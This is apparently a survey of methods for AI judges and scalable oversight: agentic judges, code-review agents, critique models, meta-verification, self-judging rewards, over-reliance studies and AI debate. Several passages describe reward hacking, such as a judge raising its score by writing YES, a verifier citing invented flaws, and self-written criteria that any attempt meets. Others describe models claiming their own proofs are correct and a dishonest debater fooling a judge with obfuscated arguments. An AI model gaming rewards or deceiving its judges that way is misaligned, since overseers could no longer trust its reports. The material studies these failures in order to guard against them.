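Investigation helps a judge much less when there is little to check. You et al. compared five agentic judges with three ordinary reasoning models on pairs of finished answers. On RM-Bench, the best agentic judge scored 83.7% and the best ordinary one 73.9%, but the other four agentic judges scored lower than all three ordinary ones. On JudgeBench, the best agentic judge scored 66.7% and the best ordinary one 67.7%. The judges use different underlying models, so these scores cannot isolate the effect of tools, but they suggest that agentic judges do not always give better verdicts.

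### A judge for whole research projects

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) had eight AI systems each attempt 100 tasks based on published papers. For each task, the system received the scientific problem from a paper, but not the paper's method or findings, and had to produce its own study. The researchers built a judging agent on Claude Opus 5 to find out what went wrong in the 800 runs, and usually gave it 90 minutes per run.

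For each run, the judge receives a package of evidence:

- the task and a description of the data
- the complete log of the run
- the final code, data files and report
- where they exist, the scoring program, every score the system obtained from it, and the correct answers

Some logs exceed four million characters, so the judge uses a search tool to extract the parts it needs. It can also run code. It must cover six stages of the research in turn: planning, retrieving sources, carrying out the work, analysing the results, writing the report and reviewing it. A final part covers problems that spread from one stage to another.

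For every fault, the judge explains what the system did, why it matters and what the most charitable reading is. It must also cite evidence that someone else could look up, such as a line in the log, a file name or an exact value. Nine rules address mistakes that earlier versions of the judge made. For example, the judge must assess the final code, not a draft that the system abandoned, and must look up every citation in the record of searches. It should repeat a calculation only if a number looks suspicious, it cannot settle the matter by reading, and the calculation takes little compute.

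A judge that reads only a system's report can miss claims that the code and results files don't support. One system claimed to have checked its results by cataloguing 30 passages in one historical text and 14 in another, but nothing in its code did this. An AI grader that never compared the report with the code had given the work full marks. In another run, the system reported that removing half of a neural network's connections cut the network's energy use to about 596 picojoules, but the figure in its results file was 1,191.4, the same as before the removal.

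The judge gives a system no credit for admitting a flaw without fixing it. This was the most common failure, found in 82.5% of runs.

A simple program then checks the judge's document. The document must usually be at least 16,000 characters long, report at least 28 faults, cover every stage, and give specific evidence for at least 85% of the faults. If it fails, the judge starts again with a list of what was wrong and instructions to report at least five more faults than before. Once a document passes, a model assigns each fault to one of 45 failure patterns, or to none.

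The program can confirm that a fault comes with a line number, but not that the line shows the fault. The quota is a bigger concern because it gives the judge a reason to include doubtful faults, especially when a run is good. It suits a study that aims to catalogue failures, but anyone using this judge to supply rewards should first remove it.

Three experts labelled 50 of the runs to calibrate the judge. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the 45 patterns, the judge's kappa with the experts was 0.75, compared with 0.53 for a model that read the transcript in a single call. On the four broader causes behind the patterns, the kappas were 0.83 and 0.62. The judge also found 81% of the faults the experts identified, while the single call found 64%.

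These results are encouraging, but the two judges differed in both their evidence and their instructions, so it isn't clear how much each difference contributed. The experts had also refined the pattern definitions on the same 50 runs, which may make agreement look higher than it would be on new runs.

### Several reviewers for one change

Fei and colleagues divided the evaluation into stages but had one agent do all of them and told it not to launch others. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, an announcement from March 2026, describes a product that uses several agents to review pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase. The company introduced it because code per engineer had tripled in a year and many changes were getting only a quick look.

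According to Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code*, several agents examine a code change and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A verification step then checks their findings against how the code behaves, to remove false alarms. The system merges duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and attaches them to the relevant lines. InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Agent-Based Code Review for Claude Code* (2026) reports that larger and more complex changes get more agents. A person still decides whether to accept the change.

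Anthropic runs the system on nearly all of its own pull requests. The share that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. According to further company figures in daily.dev's *Code Review for Claude Code*, the agents found problems in 84% of large pull requests, with an average of 7.5 each, and engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25.

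More comments don't necessarily mean fewer bugs get through, and these figures don't include the bugs the agents missed. The error rate depends on engineers marking wrong findings, which they may just ignore instead. A comparison with a single agent on the same budget would also be useful. Still, code review suits delegation well, since bugs are usually easier to confirm than to find.

### Setting the criteria before the work comes back

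A judge can assign helpers by a fixed list, as in code review, or a model can learn when and how to delegate. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, trained models to launch copies of themselves. The parent gives each child a goal, any material it needs and a format for the result. It can launch several children at once if their tasks are independent, or wait for one result before setting the next task. Children can also launch their own children.

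Training rewards each copy for completing its own task and can add a bonus for the share of its child copies that succeed. Using the share rather than the number removes an incentive to launch children just to collect bonuses. The parent invents the children's tasks as it goes, so these tasks usually have no answer key. The researchers used an exact check where they had one and an AI judge elsewhere.

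In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, from October 2026, the parent lists weighted criteria for success before the child starts, and it cannot change them afterwards to suit the result. A separate call to the same model then scores the child's work from 0 to 1 on each criterion. A child that does not complete its task gets zero.

The same model writes the criteria, does the work and applies the criteria. If one reward trained all three tasks, the easiest way to raise the scores might be to write criteria that any attempt would meet, such as "the report discusses the data". The researchers therefore train criteria-writing separately. They copy the situation at the moment of delegation and have the model attempt the subtask several times. An exact check or an outside AI judge labels each attempt a success or failure. The model earns a higher reward for its criteria if they rank the successes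 above the failures.

For a success that scores s_i and a failure that scores s_j, the penalty is

max(0, δ − s_i + s_j),

where δ is the lead that the success should have. Suppose δ is 0.1. If the success scores 0.9 and the failure 0.4, there is no penalty. If the success scores 0.6 and the failure 0.8, the penalty is 0.3. Criteria that give every attempt full marks also incur a penalty, of 0.1, so making them easier does not help.

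The researchers tested the method on two kinds of text game. In one, the model has to craft items from other items, and in the other, several agents have to coordinate. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

| Training method | Crafting | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive Agent Optimization | 68.9% | 51.9% |
| Scores from untrained criteria | 72.3% | 51.1% |
| Scores from trained criteria | 74.8% | 60.3% |
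| The same, plus a reward for useful delegation | 74.3% | 65.1% |

The full method beat Recursive Agent Optimization by 5.4 points on crafting and 13.1 on coordination. On the coordination games, the model's own criteria helped only after it had learned to write them. The full method needed about 36,000 calls to the outside judge, compared with 148,000 for Recursive Agent Optimization.

When the researchers added a reward for criteria that spread the scores widely, the success rate on crafting fell to 65.8%. Like the measure that Qian and colleagues used to select rubrics, this reward does not depend on which attempts score higher.

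This work used one small model, with four billion parameters, in artificial games where a program could verify the final result. To evaluate a research paper this way, somebody would have to supply reliable labels for at least some of the subtasks. Otherwise the criteria could be learned only from the judge's own opinion.

### What should an assignment contain?

A judging agent can use the main idea without any training by deciding, before it assigns a check, what a satisfactory report must contain. In the clinic example, the judge told the data helper only to compare the data with their documentation. If the helpers had answered "pass" without happening to mention the 1,800 blanks, the judge would have accepted the paper's main result.

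A better assignment might look like this:

| Part | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Question | Are any outcomes missing, and could the way the code treats them favour one group? |
| Material | Use the raw data, the documentation and the analysis code. Do not change the original files. |
| Evidence | Give the number of missing outcomes in each group, the line of code that handles them and the sentence that defines them, even if you find no fault. |
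| Answer | "Yes", "no" or "unresolved". If unresolved, explain what information would settle it. |
| Other concerns | Mention anything else that looks wrong, but do not investigate it. |

The judge could write this before knowing about the blanks, since missing outcomes are a common problem in medical studies. The question is narrow enough to answer but covers both the data and the code, because the fault lies in how they fit together. The evidence lets the judge check the answer without repeating the whole task. The last instruction lets the helper report a fault that the judge didn't ask about.

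A helper most needs permission to answer "unresolved" when the evidence is incomplete. Suppose the documentation did not explain what a blank meant. If all 1,800 patients missed their appointments, the reminders made almost no difference. If they all came, only 8.7% of the reminder group missed appointments, and the reminders seem to work very well. A helper that had to choose between "yes" and "no" would be guessing, and the judge might mistake the guess for a finding. If the helper can answer "unresolved", the judge knows to ask the clinics.

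A helper could also avoid mistakes by leaving every difficult question unresolved. For judges that may abstain, You et al. therefore recommend reporting both accuracy and the share of cases decided. The same two figures would show whether a helper is careful or just avoids difficult questions.

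## Who checks the helpers' reports?

A critique is a helper's statement of what is wrong with an artefact. It may describe a flaw that does not exist, so the judge has to check it like any other report. A second helper could check the critique, but that helper can make mistakes too, and so can a third. This regress can end only if the reports at some level are easy enough for the judge to check alone.

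### When is a critique easier to judge than the artefact?

With a specific critique, the judge knows where to look. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, give the example of a program that should open files only in the folder "/safedir". The program checks whether the file's path starts with those characters. A model pointed out that a folder with a similar name would also pass. A reviewer could easily miss this flaw, but anyone who has read the critique can confirm it by trying "/safedir2".

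Some critiques are as hard to judge as the artefact. Suppose a helper objects that the clinic paper's statistical tests treat every appointment as independent, although many patients have several. The judge has no training in statistics and can't tell whether this matters. Asking further questions may not help. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) point out that assessing a plan to solve climate change may raise complex economic questions, which may in turn depend on predictions about the climate.

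A report that lists no flaws is even harder to check, because it gives the judge no specific claim to examine. The only way to test it is to search the artefact again. Checking critiques therefore catches invented flaws much better than missed ones.

### Critiques of summaries

OpenAI's early studies tested whether critiques help people find flaws. Saunders and colleagues trained a model on human-written critiques of short summaries that each covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. They asked people to find as many flaws as they could in new summaries. Some also saw eight critiques from the model, which they could use, edit or ignore.

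People who saw the model's suggestions found about 50% more flaws, but they might have accepted false critiques. To check this, the researchers included summaries whose writers had deliberately hidden a flaw. People found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers also judged whether each critique of their summary was valid. They accepted 71% of the critiques made with help and 73% of those made without. The suggestions therefore did not make people's critiques noticeably less accurate, although the writers judged more than a quarter invalid either way.

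Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that people could evaluate these summaries fairly easily, in about ten minutes or less, and that the benefit might not carry over to harder tasks.

They also found that a model may detect a flaw without reporting it. To measure this, they had a model write two answers to the same question and chose the better one in two ways:

- **By detection.** The model estimates how likely each answer is to contain a flaw, and the researchers keep the answer with the lower estimate.
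- **By critique.** The model criticises each answer, a person judges how serious the reported flaws are, and the researchers keep the answer with the less serious flaws.

If the first method picks better answers, the model's estimates contain information that its critiques do not convey. The first method did pick better answers for summaries and a type of logic puzzle, but not for addition or reading comprehension. On summaries, the gap was about the same for small and large models.

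The gap does not prove that the model is hiding anything. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model might recognise a writer's style and predict that this writer makes more mistakes, without identifying any particular mistake. Either way, a judge who sees only critiques would miss the warning. It may help to show the judge the model's estimate too, as a reason to check an answer more closely even when the model reports no flaw.

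### Critiques of code

McAleese and colleagues trained a model called CriticGPT to critique code rather than summaries. Experienced contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They also checked that an existing AI critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this. The contractors then rated several critiques of each program. Because they knew about at least one real bug, they could tell whether a critique had found it. The researchers used these ratings to train a reward model, which they then used to train CriticGPT.

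CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors from the same pool, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

CriticGPT reported more trivial or imaginary problems than people did. A critic that lists more problems is more likely to include the real one, but also false ones. The researchers could adjust this trade-off by changing how strongly they favoured long critiques, but did not know which setting would produce the best training data. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

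The researchers also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had identified a problem and rated the answer substantially lower because of it. When people re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised. Some reviewers may also have accepted a convincing but false critique.

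Both studies used models less capable than today's. Neither trained a policy on the improved human judgments, which left open the important question of whether such training would improve the policy's work.

### Do critiques of critiques help?

Saunders and colleagues proposed training "critiquers of critiquers" as a next step. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether each further level of critique makes the judgment easier. At the first level, a critic reads two answers to a question, assesses their reasoning and gives an answer of its own. At the second level, another critic reads the two answers and two first-level critiques. A third-level critic reads all of these and two second-level critiques.

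In the first experiment, people did all the work. The 32 participants worked on five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions, and they continued to the third level on two of the sets. More levels take more effort, so the researchers compared each result with majority votes that took about the same total effort. For example, they counted one third-level critique and everything it builds on as equivalent to seven separate answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the two sets that went to the third level.

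| Level | English, one person | English, vote with equal effort | Maths, one person | Maths, vote with equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 49.1 | 57.0 | 66.3 | 85.9 |
| Critique | 58.1 | 63.3 | 82.5 | 88.3 |
| Critique of critiques | 60.9 | 63.0 | 90.6 | 91.2 |
| Third level | 67.2 | 67.2 | 93.8 | 93.8 |

Accuracy rose at every level, and participants became more confident. But much of the improvement in maths came from the extra work, since a vote among seven answers already reached 85.9%. On both sets, the third level beat the best vote at a lower level by at most about four points, or two to three questions. The results are evidence that critiques of critiques help, but the benefit is smaller than it appears in the columns for one person.

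In the second experiment, the same people judged answers and critiques from two AI models on questions the models answered better than the people did. The last row shows the model's own highest accuracy at any level.

| What the person saw | Maths, Qwen2.5-7B | Maths, Qwen2.5-72B | English, Qwen2.5-7B | English, Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 43.8% | 43.8% | 34.4% | 34.4% |
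| Two AI answers | 53.1% | 68.8% | 59.4% | 67.2% |
| Also two AI critiques | 56.3% | 70.3% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| Also two critiques of critiques | 54.7% | 65.6% | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| *AI alone, best level* | 50.8% | 64.1% | 64.8% | 68.0% |

Most of the improvement over answering unaided came at the first level, when people saw the AI's answers. In three of the four settings, people did best at the second level and slightly worse at the third. In the fourth, accuracy fell at the second level and rose at the third. These differences are too small and irregular to establish an ideal number of levels.

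The researchers also removed questions that a model always answered correctly or always incorrectly. This leaves out cases where every answer and critique contains the same mistake, which are dangerous for oversight.

In the third experiment, where AI models did everything, further levels of critique rarely improved much on the models' first answers. When both answers were wrong, a critic based on Gemma 2 9B found the correct answer 13.6% of the time. The figure fell to 4.8% at the second level when both critiques were wrong, and to 2.7% at the third. For Qwen2.5-14B, it was below 2% at every level. These were small models, and current ones might do much better, but adding levels cannot help if each critic repeats the mistake it should correct.

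### Checking whether reported flaws exist

Training an AI judge only to reach the right verdict can teach it to invent reasons. DeepSeek encountered this problem when it trained a model to grade mathematical proofs, as Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. The model, called a verifier, lists the flaws in a proof and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for minor errors and 0 for a fatal one. At first, its reward depended only on the format of its report and on how close its score came to an expert's:

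R = R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

Here s′ is the verifier's score and s is the expert's. Suppose an expert gives a proof 0.5 because one step lacks a justification. If the verifier also gives 0.5 but reports an error that does not exist, R_score is 1 and the verifier earns the full reward.

The researchers therefore added a second check, which they call meta-verification. Mathematical experts rated the verifier's reports, and the researchers used the ratings to train a model that judges whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. The verifier's reward became

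R = R_format × R_score × R_meta,

where R_meta is the quality of the report according to this second model. In the example, an R_meta of 0 would remove the whole reward.

After this change, the average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed just as accurate. The second model also measured this improvement, so some of it could come from the verifier learning what that model rewards. New expert ratings would have been a stronger test.

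The same check applies to the model that writes the proofs, which must also assess them. Its reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times the quality of its self-assessment. A worthless proof therefore earns 0.24 if the model correctly explains what is wrong with it, and nothing if the model claims it is perfect. Shao and colleagues introduced this because the model had tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find errors.

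Meta-verification also allowed DeepSeek to label new proofs without experts. The verifier examines each proof several times. Whenever it reports a flaw, several further checks vote on whether the flaw is real. If enough of the reports giving the lowest score are upheld, the proof receives that score. If no examination finds a real flaw, the proof receives full marks. The system discards unclear cases or sends them to experts. This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments.

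The final model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, with experts assessing the proofs. This shows that the whole system worked very well on proofs, but not how much meta-verification contributed. Like any check on critiques, the labelling procedure can't catch an error that the verifier never reports. If the verifier misses the same error in every attempt, the faulty proof enters the training data with full marks.

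### Can a judge check its own reasoning?

DeepSeek still needed experts to train its checks. RecurSE, a method from August 2026, has a copy of the judge assess the judge's reasoning and uses that assessment as the only reward. In *RECURSE*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) describe the training loop:

1. The judge applies a rubric to an answer, explaining its reasoning and marking each criterion YES or NO. It does this eight times.
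2. A copy of the judge scores each of the eight attempts against a second rubric, which describes good judging.
3. Training makes reasoning that scored above the group's average more likely.
4. The copy receives the judge's updated weights, and the loop repeats.

In an early version, the copy also answered YES or NO to each criterion in the second rubric, and the reward was the share of YES answers. This created a shortcut because the judge and its copy have the same weights. Training that made the judge more likely to write YES did the same to the copy, which raised the reward.

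The researchers express the copy's score as

S = aU + bB + ε,

where U is the quality of the reasoning, B is the tendency to write YES, and ε is noise. If b is above zero, the reward can rise without any improvement in U. Between steps 10 and 100 of training, the average reward rose from 0.465 to 0.698, while the judge's accuracy rose by only 0.1 percentage points. The share of criteria it marked YES grew from 73.0% to 79.1%.

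The researchers then had the copy give one overall score from 0 to 4, so writing YES more often no longer raised the score directly. Over the same number of steps, the reward rose from 0.484 to 0.656 and accuracy rose by 6.3 points, while the share of YES marks fell slightly. The 0 to 4 scale has no special advantage, since training depends only on how the eight attempts compare. The improvement came from having the copy produce a different kind of output than the judge does.

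This removed one shortcut, but training still had to stop early. The reward doesn't use correct answers, so nothing corrects the copy if its scores become less reliable. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B before training, at the point the researchers selected (about step 130), and at the end (step 200).

| Accuracy | Before | Selected point | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult criteria used to choose when to stop | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
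| Full rubrics from the same field | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| HealthBench, medical answers | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| RubricBench, pairs of answers | 76.0% | 79.1% | 77.8% |
| ProfBench, professional tasks | 73.1% | 74.7% | 71.5% |

Someone who watched only the first row would have continued training, even though the judge was getting worse on everything else. To choose a stopping point, Liu and colleagues used 100 prompts with human-checked labels. They calculated

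V = (A + 2(1 − e)) / 3,

where A is the judge's accuracy and e is the average error in the copy's scores, as a fraction of the scale. The copy's error counts twice because training compares two scores at a time, and either could be wrong. V peaked near step 130. After that, the copy's scores became less reliable.

At the chosen stopping points, accuracy on the difficult criteria had risen by 12.9 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B, 5.2 for Gemma-4-E4B and 3.9 for Qwen3.6-27B. These figures may somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers used the same criteria to choose when to stop. On the three separate tests in the table, the gains were 1.6 to 3.4 points for Qwen3.5-9B, 0.9 to 3.7 for Gemma-4-E4B and 1.1 to 2.0 for Qwen3.6-27B.

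RecurSE therefore needs far fewer human labels, but it still needs some. Without the 100 checked prompts, a developer would not know when the copy's scores had stopped being useful.

### How people use the reports

People who have the chance to correct a helper can still accept mistakes they would have avoided alone, which is called *over-reliance*. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that people might always defer to an answer that comes with a persuasive explanation, which would defeat the purpose of involving them.

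Average accuracy can hide the harm of following a helper blindly. If the helper is usually right, blind trust may raise a person's average accuracy while making their judgments worse whenever the helper is wrong. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about Google DeepMind's work, Sophie Bridgers therefore recommends measuring cases where the AI is right separately from cases where it is wrong. Ideally, a report helps in the first kind of case and does no harm in the second.

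Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, looked for such a report in a fact-checking experiment on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 75.1% for the average person. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI.

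The researchers then showed different groups of people different parts of the AI's report on these difficult sentences. One group saw only search results and quotations from the sources. Seeing these raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was correct. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance.

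Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unassisted people when it was wrong. Showing two reports that argued for opposite verdicts avoided this harm but did not help when the AI was right. Overall, showing only the evidence worked best. When people with this evidence judged the 280 difficult sentences and the AI judged the rest, accuracy on the whole set was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people had no help.

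The evidence no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences in a later round, when the raters had more practice and their unassisted accuracy on the whole set had risen to 82.7%. Showing the full report with the AI's confidence reduced accuracy in that round. Help that works for beginners may therefore need retesting once they improve.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) reported a similar problem across eight datasets, which included deceptive AI behaviour and unsafe plans. They compared unassisted people with people who received one of two kinds of help. In the first, a model offered up to three possible answers with reasons. In the second, it split the task into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

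| Correct human verdicts | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers, all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Possible answers, where the model was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Subtasks, all questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Subtasks, where the model was wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's errors. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison does not prove the help caused this difference. A likely reason is that, in the second method, the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks on questions about different cultures. People mostly reviewed its answers and had few questions to answer themselves, so splitting the task did not make their judgment more independent.

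Shi and colleagues suggest showing people evidence without a verdict, or asking people for their own judgment before they see the model's. They did not test the second remedy. To apply it in the clinic example, the judge would read the definition of a blank outcome and decide how the analysis should treat it before seeing the code helper's "pass".

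## How does debate find the part that needs checking?

In debate, a model can reply to an objection to its work, and its opponent can answer the reply. The exchange continues until the remaining disagreement is simple enough for the judge to settle. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train models on questions that people cannot judge directly. Two models state their answers and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which model gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

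### One path through a tree

Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One model, Alice, recommends Alaska, and another, Bob, recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. All the possible statements and replies form an enormous tree, and the debate follows only one path through it. If both models choose their strongest reply at each point, the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur who cannot judge the moves of two professional Go players can still learn which player is probably better by seeing who wins.

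The saving is easier to see when a question has an exact answer, such as how many primes there are in a range. Suppose Alice claims there are 19 primes from 1 to 64, when there are really 18. Alice must also say how many lie in each half. The two counts have to add up to 19, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits that half the same way, and they continue until one number is left.

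| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 18 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 7 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 3 |
| 57–64 | 3 | 2 |
| 57–60 | 2 | 1 |
| 57–58 | 1 | 0 |
| 57 | 1 | 0 |

The judge checks that Alice's counts add up at each step, then checks a single number. Alice loses because 57 is 3 × 19, not a prime. Narrowing a billion numbers down to one takes 30 splits, so the judge's work hardly grows with the size of the question. If her opponent always picks a half with a wrong count, Alice can win only by giving the correct count at the start.

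Bob needs to refute only one of Alice's claims. In a debating competition, a speaker loses marks for leaving an argument unanswered, so a human judge may need instructions to let one refuted claim decide the debate. This rule would be unfair to arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters making such arguments state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak piece only if the other side overstated its confidence in it.

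Debate rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues consider this an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

### How much can a debate settle?

Irving and colleagues proved that debate can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with limited memory, with a judge that only has to make quick checks. Recursive reward modelling can also reach this class in theory. Without an opponent, such a judge could confirm only answers that have a short proof. For example, there may be no short proof of whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go, because the answer depends on every possible reply. Two perfect debaters could settle it by playing the game, and the judge would only have to apply the rules and count the score.

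The proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power and always make the best possible statement. Irving and colleagues therefore present it as an analogy and do not expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE. The proof does establish that, in principle, a weak judge does not limit the method.

Under the same assumption, the judge also has very little to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many bits of a debate a judge must inspect. In its method, Alice writes out every step of the calculation that leads to the verdict, and Bob points to one wrong step. The judge reads that step's number, its result and its two inputs. For a calculation with s steps, this comes to about log₂ s + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a million steps and 43 for a trillion.

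They also proved that if the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must inspect at least log₂ n of them, which is about 20 for an input of a million bits. Choosing at random what to read can lower this minimum by at most three bits.

These numbers measure how much the judge reads, not how difficult the material is to judge. One bit might record whether an experiment was ethical, which could take a person a day to decide. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how questions about human values would change the total, and whether the result still holds when the debaters' computing power is limited.

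### What if nobody can find the flaw?

To win the debate about primes, Bob had to know which half contained the error. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano report that when people debated physics problems in front of human judges, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a wrong answer in which neither side could find the mistake. In what they call an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but only a few of the many steps are wrong, and the honest debater cannot tell which.

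They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that it is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice dishonestly claims that it is prime because it has no factors below some number X and none above X. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which one. If he guesses, Alice splits the chosen range again, and he has to guess again.

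The judge cannot simply side with Bob, because a dishonest Bob could make the same complaint about a long, correct argument. In both cases, Bob insists that there is an error somewhere, and nearly every step the judge might check is right.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would fool a judge, since Bob could explain that factoring is much harder than checking the proof behind the test. But they could build less obvious versions for all the physics questions they studied. To do so, they pick a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong.

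Suppose Alice argues for F, which is false, and nobody in the debate can settle whether A is true. She claims that A is true and that A implies F. The first claim is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true, so exactly one of them is false, but nobody knows which. Alice can split each claim again with another uncertain statement. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of them false, and a judge who checks one at random will almost certainly find that it is true.

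Barnes and Christiano concluded that people may be able to trust debate only when random checks would find a flaw. The argument would have to be short, or robust enough that its conclusion holds unless many of its steps are wrong. They expect iterated amplification to have the same problem, since it also relies on answers to subquestions that people may be unable to check.

### Writing out the whole argument

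One solution, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), is to require Alice to write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob examines every step and points to a wrong one, and the judge checks only that step. The method is "doubly efficient" because an honest debater needs only a moderate amount of computation to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the argument.

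In one example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn, and Alice reviews the published studies. Alice has to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, but people may disagree about what counts as one. Alice therefore estimates the probability that a person would see a flaw in a given study, say 75%. If Bob disputes the estimate, the judge asks human raters whether they see a flaw. Alice wins if the share who do is close enough to 75%.

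Small errors in these estimates could add up over a long argument, so the proof assumes a limit on their combined effect. If every probability changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must change by less than K × δ, for some number K. The number of human judgments then grows with K², not with the length of the argument.

That number can still be enormous. For K = 1, the protocol requires roughly 20 million human judgments on the disputed step. Theorists seldom try to minimise such constants, so a practical version could probably use far fewer, but the proof does not show how many would be enough.

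Having to write everything out is a bigger limitation. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model might solve a problem with a short computation, while the version people can judge is far too long for the model to produce. A programmer in Alice's position would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any objection before a reviewer raised it.

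### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to the tree but gives Bob an easier task. Alice, the prover, still divides the main claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each is to be true. Alice then chooses which estimate to dispute and must say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim until a person judges the last one.

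Suppose Alice divides a false claim into 1,000 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob estimates that each subclaim is 99.9% likely to be true, but that one is false, which makes the main claim false. Alice earns a large reward only if she picks a subclaim on which Bob is badly wrong. She will almost certainly pick a true one, where Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1 percentage points, so obfuscation earns her very little.

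The same strategy also works against some honest arguments. Suppose all 1,000 subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them. A dishonest Bob could give each a 99.9% chance of being true and insist that one is false. He would be completely wrong about the conclusion but almost right about every subclaim, so Alice would have no large error to point to.

The method can therefore confirm only conclusions that are less sensitive to errors in their parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this condition stability. If the probability of an error in each subclaim is at most ε, the probability of an error in the conclusion must be at most ρ × ε. A conclusion that needs all 1,000 subclaims to be true has a ρ of 1,000. If it needs only a majority to be true, and two thirds are, ρ is about 4.

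An honest Alice can win if the argument is stable and she can answer every subclaim in it. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so the reward for exposing Bob's error outweighs any losses in earlier rounds. If no stable argument exists, the method rejects the claim even when it is true. This makes the method less useful, but it still protects the judge from obfuscated arguments.

The guarantee has some weaknesses:

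- It holds on average over many questions, so the verdict on a particular question can still be wrong.
- Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. Training would have to settle on a pair of strategies in which Alice commits first and Bob gives the best response.
- The bound on Bob's computation includes the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. With two subclaims, this is 64. With ten, it is more than a billion.

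An early version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem, caused by how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

### Checking at random

The same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen also proposed a simpler method for the same kind of problem. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, let Bob choose at random what to check, but only after making sure that Alice's argument is robust enough for a random check to be worthwhile. The debate works like this:

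1. Alice answers the question, divides it into subclaims and says whether each is true. A rule that everyone agreed on beforehand, such as a majority vote, must turn these answers into Alice's main answer.
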